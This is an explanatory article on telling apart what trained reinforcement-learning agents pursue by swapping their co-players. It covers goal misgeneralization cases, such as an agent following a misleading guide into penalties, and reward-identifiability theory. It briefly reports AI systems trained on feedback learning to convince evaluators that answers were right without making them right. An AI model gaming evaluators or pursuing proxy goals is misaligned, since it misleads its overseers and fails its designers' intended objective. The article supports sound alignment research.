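# Testing learned agents with unfamiliar co-players to find out what they optimise

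## What does it mean to ask what a learned agent optimises?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes its surroundings, called the environment, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, or single run of the task, such as one game of chess. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

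That line describes what training selects for and leaves open what training has found. Training keeps policies that score well for whatever reason, and two very different policies can earn the same return in every training situation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the purpose that training gave a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. In the paper's example, a bottle cap has a purpose because a designer searched through possible caps for one that keeps water in, but it has no goal because it runs no search of its own. A trained neural network may be like the cap, or it may compare plans and pick those that lead to some outcome, and its training score is not enough to tell which.

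Behavioural tests can address a more modest version of the question, which is what outcome the agent keeps bringing about when circumstances change. If the agent learned alone in a maze, a researcher can change the maze and watch what it does. Many agents learn with co-players, and a researcher can change those too.

### Co-players as part of the environment

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. At each step, every player sees part of the current state and picks an action. The actions together determine the next state, usually with an element of chance, and each player receives its own reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this model for DeepMind's suite of tests with unfamiliar agents, and lets a player's policy depend on everything the player has seen and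 done so far. A co-player is any other agent acting in the same environment. It is a partner where the two agents share an interest and a rival where their interests conflict.

Agents often learn such games through self-play, playing against copies of themselves or alongside agents that are training with them. In the simplest arrangement, which Murphy calls independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

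There is exact mathematics behind this shortcut. Write *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) for the probability that the game moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* and its co-players take the combination of actions *b*. If the co-players' policies are fixed, the agent can average over what they are going to do:

$$T_{\text{agent}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \Pr(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

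Averaging over the co-players' actions gives the transition rule and expected reward of a single-agent problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that the optimal policy of this problem is exactly a best response, the policy that earns the highest return against those co-players. The reduction also works for co-players with memories, provided the state includes those memories. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) uses a version in which the co-players' policies are a hidden variable, so the agent has to work out from their actions whom it is dealing with. The reduction fails while the co-players are still learning, because the average then shifts from one episode to the next. A tester can avoid this by freezing every policy first.

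The rules *T* in the formula and each player's reward function are part of the game, but the probabilities Pr(*b* | *s*) depend on the co-players. Replacing the co-players changes the left-hand side, so the agent faces a different problem even though the rules and the reward stay the same.

For example, in a small game from Garrido-Merchán, two partners each pick one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the table cell where their choices meet.

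| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the partner always plays 0, the best response is 0, which earns 10. If the partner always plays 1, action 0 earns −20 and the best response is 1. If the partner picks at random, the cautious action 2 earns the most on average, at 1.33, against −3.33 for action 0 and −4.67 for action 1. An agent that always plays 0 would score well with the first partner and badly with the second. We could not tell from its scores alone whether it was trying to get the highest payoff but had misjudged the partner, or had only learned to play 0.

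Larger games show similar drops. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams trained with two standard methods won about 60% of their games under conditions familiar from training and roughly 20% under new ones. Those conditions include the opponents' strategies and other factors outside the team's control, so co-players account for an unknown share of the drop. In cooperative games, one likely contributor is convention, an arbitrary but mutually expected way of coordinating, such as which side to pass on. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses the phrase "arbitrary handshake" for the habit of relying on one specific response from a familiar partner, though, as its title indicates, the algorithm it studied learned the game rather than habits of this kind.

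### The objective wished for, written down and revealed

When an agent does badly with unfamiliar co-players, it matters which objective it has failed to meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they wrote down to build the system, which in reinforcement learning means the reward function. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system does.

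If the written objective differs from what the user wanted, the specification is faulty. Murphy gives the well-known thought experiment of an agent whose reward counts paper clips and which turns the world into a paper-clip factory because the user forgot to specify any constraints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory case in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

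The written objective and the revealed one can differ even without such a fault. The same report describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that stayed in the same location throughout training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nothing was wrong with rewarding the agent for collecting the coin, but during training, going to that location always meant getting the coin too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze task with the same flaw, in which every door is red. Rewarding the agent for reaching a door then gives it no reason to prefer doors to red things, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects would show which of the two it goes for.

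### Goal misgeneralization

The coin agent is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires but fail to achieve that goal. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, meaning that an observer can view the system as performing another task well.

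The first part needs a test for capability, and their test is provisional. A system is capable of a task if it could be tuned to perform the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. They added this requirement to an earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues, which required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. The addition matters a good deal when the new situation is a new partner, because an agent that cannot handle the partner at all lacks the necessary skills, and its low score is no evidence about its goal.

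In one of their experiments, an agent moves about a grid, earning +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing by themselves, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and collecting shields makes sense. They then ran it for 200 steps, long enough that trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters and made shields useless. The agent kept collecting shields capably, and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, was enough to remove the problem.

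No one had rewarded the agent for shields. Training even included the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent ate apples and received reward for them. But a policy that always favoured shields also did well in the first 25 steps, and that was enough for the agent to learn it.

Shah and colleagues attach two caveats to the definition, and both limit what any test of this kind can show. First, several goals can fit the same behaviour. The shield collector's behaviour, for example, fell somewhere on a spectrum between wanting shields only when monsters are near and wanting them always. The revealed objective also depends on the setting in which the observer watches the agent, so there is no single objective to discover. Second, the definition does not assume that the agent represents a goal internally or desires to pursue it. "The agent pursues shields" summarises what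 the agent does across situations, and leaves open what goes on inside the network.

Such a summary can be empty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the optimum. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such safeguard is enough. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always refine the description further. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also argue that the problem is harder when other agents are present. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and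 a researcher watching them both has the same difficulty.

The objection is sound against trying to infer an agent's one true goal, but it is weaker against comparing two candidate descriptions. To compare "reaches its own targets" with "follows its companion", for example, a researcher needs only a situation in which they predict different behaviour. The result can then count against one of them. It cannot rule out every contrived alternative, such as "reaches its own targets, except when the companion is a stranger", and the case for setting those aside rests on simplicity and further tests.

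Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also observe that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, and that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. Success can be hard to interpret too, because an agent can pursue the intended goal and still be drawn to something irrelevant. In a grid with a key but no door to unlock, their language-model agent reached its goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% went towards the key.

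### Proxies that depend on particular partners

Reaching the coin's old location is a proxy goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a proxy goal as a reward function whose best policies resemble those of the true goal in most training situations but differ radically in some new ones. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner nearly always leads to the cheese. They call a maze distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls short on the true goal there. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is distinguishing because a mouse can go straight to the corner and miss the cheese.

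Fixed co-players are effectively part of the environment, so they can play the same role as the cheese's position in the maze. A partner-specific proxy is a pattern of behaviour, such as following a companion, that earns reward only while the co-players behave as they did in training. Suppose a new employee gets to the weekly meeting on time for months by following the colleague at the next desk. Then the colleague joins another team, and the employee follows the colleague to the wrong room. The employee can still find a room and still has a calendar to consult, but following the colleague no longer leads to the meeting. Shah and colleagues found that an artificial agent did much the same when they replaced its expert guide with a misleading one.

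The employee's instructions were correct, so this case differs from a badly specified reward. If the manager had paid a bonus for every meeting room entered, an employee who wandered from room to room all day would be doing exactly what the bonus encouraged. The employee would keep earning it whoever their colleagues were, and the manager would have to rewrite the scheme to fix the problem. With a partner-specific proxy, the reward as written drops when the agent's partners change, and rewriting it would not help. The agent needs experience with other partners, or some other training in which following the proxy no longer earns reward.

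But a drop in reward is not enough to show that an agent is optimising a proxy. In the three-action game above, a partner that always plays 2 limits any agent to 4, so an agent whose return falls from 10 to 4 with that partner may be doing as well as possible. A better measure is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call regret, the shortfall from the return that the best policy would have earned in the same situation. With co-players in place of mazes, this means comparing the agent's return with that of a best response to the new co-player, rather than with the agent's own return with its old partners.

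Researchers have three main ways of changing an agent's co-players. Substitution replaces one or more of the training co-players with held-out co-players, which the agent never met in training, while keeping the map, rules and reward the same. Leibo and colleagues motivate it with the example of a self-driving car maker, who cannot know in advance whether its fleet will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or most of the traffic. Perturbation keeps the familiar co-player but alters something it does, perhaps a single move, so that the researcher can see whether the agent's next actions change in response. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The runs may share a game, reward and learning algorithm, in which case the new partners lack only a history of learning together.

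## What happened when an agent's expert guide was replaced by a misleading one?

A team at DeepMind originally built the agent that kept following a misleading guide. They wanted it to watch someone else do a task, copy it on the spot and carry on after the demonstrator had left. They called this cultural transmission, because people pass on recipes and routes in much the same way. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes the agent and its training. Shah and colleagues later used the agent in their work on goal misgeneralization.

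### A hidden order and a bot that knew it

The agent moves around a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles that it must walk around, jump over or crouch under. It earns reward by entering several large coloured spheres in the right order, over and over, until the episode ends. The simulation picks the order at random and does not reveal it.

The first sphere an agent enters always earns +1. After that, the correct next sphere earns +1, a wrong one earns -1, and going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing. After a mistake, the sequence restarts from the sphere where the mistake happened. The correct order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, so with five spheres, two of the 24 possible cycles are correct. An agent that picks one at random and sticks to it has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

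An agent can find the order easily by watching the expert, a bot scripted to follow it. During training, the expert disappeared and reappeared at random moments, which the team call expert dropout. An agent that could only follow the expert would lose reward whenever the expert was gone. The agent's reward depended only on the spheres it entered itself, not on how close it stayed to the expert.

The team did add one training signal about the expert. At each step, the network had to use its memory to predict the expert's position relative to the agent, and training reduced the error in this prediction while also improving the policy. The team gave this extra error term, called an auxiliary loss, ten times the weight of the main objective and set it to zero whenever the expert was hidden. Without it, the agent ignored the expert and scored nothing.

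### From following to remembering

To measure how much an agent gained from the expert, the Cultural General Intelligence Team combined several scores into one number:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

*E* is the expert's own score. The other three are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode (*A*<sub>full</sub>), never appears (*A*<sub>solo</sub>) or leaves halfway (*A*<sub>half</sub>). Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores nothing alone. If the agent follows perfectly but stops scoring once the expert leaves, it scores 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, and the measure is 0.75. If it remembers the order, it scores 20 in both cases and the measure is 1. An agent that gains nothing from the expert scores the same in all three cases, so the measure is 0.

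In a small flat world with four spheres, this measure rose and then fell during training. After floundering at first, the agent learned to follow the expert, and the measure reached 0.75. Then it learned to remember the order, and the measure approached 1. With still more training, the measure dropped back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent could work out the correct order for itself by trying spheres and using the rewards and penalties it received.

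The team deliberately kept their main agent from reaching that last stage. A program varied the world's size, the obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert dropped out. It widened the range of tasks when the measure was high and narrowed it when the measure fell too low, so that copying the expert always worked better than experimenting. The team said they did this for expediency, since they were studying imitation and an agent that no longer relied on the expert was little use for that.

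The resulting agent remembered well. In one test the expert, either a bot or a recording of a human player, was present for 900 steps and then left for good. The agent kept scoring well for several further stretches of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout could not carry on alone. The team also checked that the information came from the expert. Each cycle gives reward in both directions, so they could have the expert demonstrate either one. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed was in the direction the expert had shown.

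Two other tests were less encouraging. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order and then left, the agent kept repeating that order by itself. When the expert began correctly and went wrong halfway through, the agent followed it into the wrong spheres. The team illustrated each result with a single episode.

### Swapping in an anti-expert

Shah and colleagues tested this more systematically. They kept the trained agent, task and reward the same, and turned off dropout so that the bot stayed for the whole episode. They then paired the agent with the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always headed for a wrong sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. Their page of recordings, *cultural transmission videos*, also includes runs with no bot.

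| Co-player in the test | What the agent did | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Followed it through the correct order | About the same as the expert's |
| Random bot | Followed it | About the same as random movement |
| None | Failed to find the order | About the same as with the random bot |
| Anti-expert | Followed it into wrong spheres | Far worse than a random policy |

An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in an episode. With the anti-expert, the agent scored well below zero because it kept entering wrong spheres, each of which subtracts 1 from the score. The size of the worlds cannot explain the difference, because the runs with the expert also used worlds larger than any in the agent's training.

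The agent had the information it needed to notice the problem, since its network receives the previous step's reward as an input. Shah and colleagues would have liked it to follow the anti-expert at first, take a penalty at the second sphere, and then start exploring. Exploring need not have lost it much reward, because after a mistake two of the other four spheres are correct next choices, one in each direction, so even a random pick would be right half the time.

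The researchers contrast this with an ordinary breakdown. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so its failure did not look like success at some other task. With the anti-expert, the agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with a moving bot. This competence made the result so bad because the agent travelled from one penalty to the next, while a stuck agent stops collecting them.

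### Was its goal to follow?

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent" (the bot). The longer paper also lists the goal as imitating the demonstration. These two goals would lead to different behaviour once the bot leaves. The earlier test with a wrong demonstration supports imitation, because the agent kept repeating the wrong order with nobody there to follow. The Cultural General Intelligence Team did not establish whether the agent memorises a path across the ground or the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres just as the expert leaves.

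It is harder to exclude the possibility that the agent may be seeking the correct order while treating the bot as infallible. During training the expert was never wrong about the order, so this policy would have looked the same as plain imitation, and the two could look the same with the anti-expert too. A long run of penalties should reduce trust in a guide only if the penalties are related to the guide's reliability. In training, a penalty while following the expert would normally have meant that the agent had made a mistake, perhaps by touching a wrong sphere on the way, and the best response was to go back to following.

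The team found a neuron in the agent's network that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere, apparently in anticipation of reward. Penalties weakened the neuron's response when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. This pattern fits an agent that gives more weight to the expert's presence than to the penalties it receives, though the evidence comes from one neuron in a few recorded episodes, and the team's interpretation is a hypothesis.

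The agent may also have lacked the skill to find the order by trial and error, which it would have needed to do well with the anti-expert. It could not do this even when alone. *cultural transmission videos* attributes the poor solo scores to training in which an expert was always present for part of the episode, so the agent had learned to expect one at the start. The team had also steered training away from the stage at which agents learn to experiment. Shah and colleagues count a capability as present if a little tuning would bring it out. That is plausible here, since the agent in the small flat world moved on from copying to experimenting, but they do not report how much tuning the final agent would have needed.

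A missing skill cannot explain the whole result, though. The agent did about as well as random movement when alone and far worse with the anti-expert, so it would have done better by acting as it does when no bot is in sight. It could also have stopped after the first sphere and kept its +1. Neither requires knowing the correct order. The details of its training matter for explaining why it stayed with a bot that lowered its reward.

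The auxiliary loss, which made the network keep track of the bot, certainly helped the agent learn to follow, but it does not force an agent to keep following. An agent can predict where a bot is while walking away from it, and the agent that became independent in the flat world had trained with the same loss. The loss does make this a slightly less clean example of a correct reward producing an unintended goal, because part of the training signal directed the network towards its co-player.

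The absence of bad experts from training seems more important. Training varied the expert's speed and how often it vanished, but never whether it was right. No episode gave the agent a reason to stop trusting the expert, and the program that adjusted the tasks ensured that copying still earned more reward than experimenting.

The agent's weights were also fixed during the test, so it received the penalties as inputs but could not be retrained by them. It could only correct its behaviour using its memory within the episode, and training had never prepared it to make that correction. The experiment therefore shows that the habit survives an episode of penalties, but not how long it would survive further training with anti-experts, which might remove it quickly.

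The behaviour clearly fits a partner-specific proxy: the agent copies the bot whether or not copying pays.

 

The result concerns one trained agent. The 100 seeds varied only the test, so they cannot show how often the same training would produce the same habit. Nobody designed the experiment to produce this failure, though. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* wrote that the case involved "no coaxing at all", unlike several of the paper's other examples.

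### Training with less reliable guides

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the original study, calls the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. It proposes training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that the agent would have to learn whom to copy and when to explore for itself. The researchers did not train such an agent.

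Noise alone may not be enough. The original agent could recall the right order from an expert with up to 30% noise in its movements, despite never meeting a noisy expert in training. Such an expert is still a good guide because it still heads for the right spheres. An anti-expert is consistently wrong, so copying it and finding the correct order require different actions.

Experiments without co-players suggest that a little variety in training can change what an agent learns to pursue. After Shah and colleagues retrained the coin-collecting agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it went for coins anywhere in the level. In the maze task where cheese usually lies in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that putting the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the available mazes was enough for the agent to learn to seek it. This worked provided that training favoured mazes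 where the agent's regret was high, which selects the informative mazes more often than chance would. Including a small number of anti-experts in training might work in the same way, but a misleading co-player is more complicated to learn about than cheese in an unusual place.

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Edward Hughes from the original team, comes closest to testing the proposed cure. Its agents learned alongside an oracle, a guide with access to the full state of the task, but the researchers corrupted some of the oracle's information so that it sometimes pursued the wrong thing. They also made the oracle visible less and less often over an episode, until the agent had to act alone. In tests, each new generation of agents watched the best agent of the previous one, and these agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience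 in a single lifetime. Pure copying could not have produced improvement from one generation to the next, so agents trained with a fallible guide can evidently both copy and explore. However, the oracle was only sometimes wrong, and an agent that copes with occasional errors might still follow a guide that is always wrong.

No direct replication of the anti-expert test seems to have appeared by late 2026. A related study, *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), removes the expert instead of making it misleading. Its simulated learners first trained with an expert present and then did the same task alone. During training, they all did better than the best learner without an expert. After the expert was removed, the learners that had learned the value of actions directly from its behaviour still did well across the environment. Others had used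 the expert to guide their own actions and had learned values only from the places this led them. The simplest of these did worse than comparable learners that had never had an expert, because their value estimates were unreliable away from the expert's usual paths.

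## Why can new co-players tell apart goals that training cannot?

An agent trained only with a reliable expert makes the same moves whether it is doing the task or following the expert. In a simple example, a room has two glass doors, with a treasure visible behind one of them. A partner picks a door, then the agent picks one, and the agent earns 1 if it reaches the treasure and 0 otherwise. In training, the partner is an expert that always picks the treasure door. A researcher thinks "seek the treasure" and "follow the partner" are equally likely descriptions of the trained agent. Under either description, we assume the agent takes the door it was not aiming for in a random 5% of episodes.

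Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two descriptions after the researcher has watched the agent:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{follow} \mid \text{moves})}{\Pr(\text{seek} \mid \text{moves})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{follow})}{\Pr(\text{seek})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{moves} \mid \text{follow})}{\Pr(\text{moves} \mid \text{seek})}$$

Under both descriptions, the agent has a 95% probability of taking the treasure door when it is beside the expert. An episode in which it takes that door therefore multiplies the odds between the two descriptions by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. An episode in which it errs multiplies them by 0.05/0.05, which is also 1. After 100 episodes the odds are still 1 to 1, and more episodes with the expert would not change them.

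If an anti-expert that always picks the empty door replaces the expert, a follower goes to the empty door with a probability of 95% and a treasure seeker with a probability of 5%. If the agent follows the anti-expert once, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of "follow the partner", and if it goes to the treasure instead, they become 19 to 1 against it.

A second episode of following would raise the odds to 361 to 1, but only if the agent's errors are independent. A trained network might make the same error every time, such as ignoring treasures on the left, so the researcher should also swap the doors. The starting odds also matter, since someone who initially thought following a tenth as likely as seeking would end the first episode at only 1.9 to 1. In the real experiment, the order of the spheres was hidden, so the agent could have been following because it relied on its guide to know the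 way. The glass doors rule out that explanation.

### What one environment leaves open

The treasure example begins with two candidate goals, but inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, usually begins without such a list. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates several kinds of ambiguity that then remain in a single environment. A reward that is the same everywhere fits anything the agent does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward, or adding 1 to every state's reward, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. They call both kinds of ambiguity representational, and no experiment can remove them.

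An experiment can distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In one maze, an agent always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* also gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. Moving the walls reveals that *y* is rewarding. In another arrangement, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare.

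In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much an agent's behaviour in one environment leaves undetermined about its reward. They assume a softly optimal agent, which usually picks the best action and picks others less often the worse they are. Its choice probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another, while an exactly optimal agent's choices show only which is best. Formally, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, or entropy, scaled by a number *λ*.

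Even this richer information falls short. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 400 rewards to find, one for each move in each square. The agent's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per square. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the following reward makes the observed policy *π* softly optimal:

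$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here *T* gives the probability of each next state, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The free function *v*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, or what the agent can expect to gain from there on. An observer can see that the agent tends to enter a certain square, but not whether that square gives a reward or only leads to one that does. More data from the same environment cannot help, because the formula already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

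### What further environments add

If the agent's reward stays the same while the transitions *T* change, a candidate reward has to fit both environments. For the 100-square grid, this gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the values of the squares in each environment. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

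can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *w̃* is the same in all states. The tildes mark the second environment. In other words, an error about which states are valuable in one environment cannot hide behind a matching error in the other.

They prove that if softly optimal behaviour is observed in two value-distinguishing environments, either no reward function fits both or exactly one does, up to adding a constant. The observer must know both policies, both sets of transitions, the discount factors *γ* and the randomness *λ*, and the agent must be softly optimal for the same reward in both environments.

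The definition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent test on a matrix. Write *T*<sub>*a*</sub> for the table of transition probabilities under action *a*, *I* for the identity matrix and *n* for the number of states. With *k* actions, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

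$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma T_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The rank counts the independent constraints on the 2*n* unknown values. It can be at most 2*n* − 1 because no behaviour can reveal the constant. Environments that differ only modestly can pass the test. Two versions of a 100-square grid passed although they differed only in how often a step to a random neighbouring square replaced the agent's intended move, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. When the probabilities are estimated, however, two nearly identical environments may pass and still give a badly inaccurate reward, because small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the reward.

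Amin and Singh assume an exactly optimal agent, whose behaviour reveals less, but let the experimenter control the transitions completely and see the agent's whole policy. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. With *d* states and rewards scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, they recover the reward to within *ε* using on the order of log(*d*/*ε*) environments.

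Their method starts with a knockout tournament. In each environment, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other, which halves the number of candidates for best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. Then, in every remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent switches, which shows where that state lies between the best and the worst. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, each tournament takes seven environments and the gambles take seven more, for a total of 21.

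No real experimenter could rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. With rewards of up to 10, even the best of the many single-maze methods they tried was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it judged worst. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible effectively reduced the ambiguity.

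Repeating the same maze would not have distinguished between the agent's possible goals. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who sees only one task repeated never learns the reward, but does not need to, because copying the first demonstration is enough to do the task well. Much the same is true of an agent trained with one expert, which earns the full reward by following the expert for as long as the expert is there.

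All these theorems assume that the agent is optimal or softly optimal in every environment the researcher observes. This is a strong assumption for a trained network. In the formula from Cao and colleagues, setting *v* to zero everywhere gives the reward *λ* log *π*(*a* | *s*), which does not depend on the transitions. An agent that has only a habit, and so acts the same way in every environment, therefore always fits a reward for acting that way. This reward function is mathematically valid but does not explain why the agent acts as it does.

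A researcher can exclude such answers by allowing only rewards for outcomes, such as reaching the treasure. If none of these rewards fits the agent's behaviour in both environments, the agent is not softly optimising any of those outcomes.

### From new environments to new co-players

Replacing an agent's co-players changes the transitions it faces but not its reward function, so testing it with a new partner can help tell apart its possible goals, just as testing it in a rebuilt maze can.

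Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of its companions. The altruism level is negative for an agent that likes to see others fail. They proved that if every agent plays in two different groups, and each pair of groups passes a rank test of the same form as the one above, an observer can recover each agent's altruism level exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant.

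One test of the method used a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The data were 1,000 recorded runs, either all from one pair of chefs or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in estimates of the chefs' intrinsic rewards was 0.225 with one pair and 0.016 with three. The error in estimates of their altruism fell from 0.076 to 0.008. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from changing the chefs' partners.

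Games add a complication, because an agent's reward may depend on what its co-player does at the same moment. The agent then responds to an average reward for each action:

$$r_{\text{agent}}(s,a) = \sum_b \Pr(b \mid s)\, r(s,a,b)$$

Suppose a rival plays left or right with equal probability. The agent receives 1 if it plays safe. If it gambles, it receives 2 against one of the rival's moves and 0 against the other, but the researcher doesn't know which move gives 2. The gamble is worth 1 on average either way, the same as playing safe, so the researcher can't tell from the agent's choices which move it is. Against a rival that always plays left, the agent gambles if left gives 2 and plays safe if right does.

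Changing the co-player can therefore change the average reward as well as the transitions, but the two-environment theorem requires the reward for each action to stay the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this problem by making intrinsic rewards depend only on the state and the agent's own action, and by treating any joint effects as part of the state.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower, whose reward the leader does not know, gives a softly optimal response. They proved that in some of these games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can never guarantee the leader a nearly optimal plan, however many responses it sees. Their method therefore chooses new policies that are likely to provoke informative responses. In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, it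 performed about as well as or better than every method they compared it with. A researcher who cannot vary the policies can still avoid overclaiming by reporting the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does when the evidence does not single one out.

The learner can also be a partner. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a helper that shares a goal with an expert but does not know what the goal is. In the main test, the expert tries to move a cart around a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. All the doors between squares are locked, and at each step the helper can open two of the current square's four doors. The helper announces its policy before each episode, in effect building a maze for the expert to solve. It then infers the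 rewards from the expert's route and picks its next policy.

After only a few episodes, the helper lost much less reward than a helper that had seen the expert respond to a single policy. It also did better when the expert sometimes made mistakes. In that case, more routes through the same maze improved the estimate somewhat, but routes through new mazes improved it much more.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also proved that a single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward. If the expert responds optimally and the helper can produce any transitions, some helper policy will draw a response that fits only the true reward, apart from scaled or shifted versions of it and the trivial constant reward. But this policy has to suit the reward that the helper is trying to find, and the theorem covers only rewards that depend on the state. The result is more useful for checking a guess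 than for making one. A helper with a candidate reward can confirm or reject it in a single episode, and a researcher who suspects a particular proxy can test it in a similar way.

The expert in these experiments knows the helper's policy before it acts. An agent that has just met a held-out co-player usually doesn't know that co-player's policy, and may respond as if the co-player were a familiar training partner. The theorems describe what a researcher could learn from an agent that adapts well. When an agent may not adapt well, an odd response could come from its goal or from a mistaken belief about its partner.

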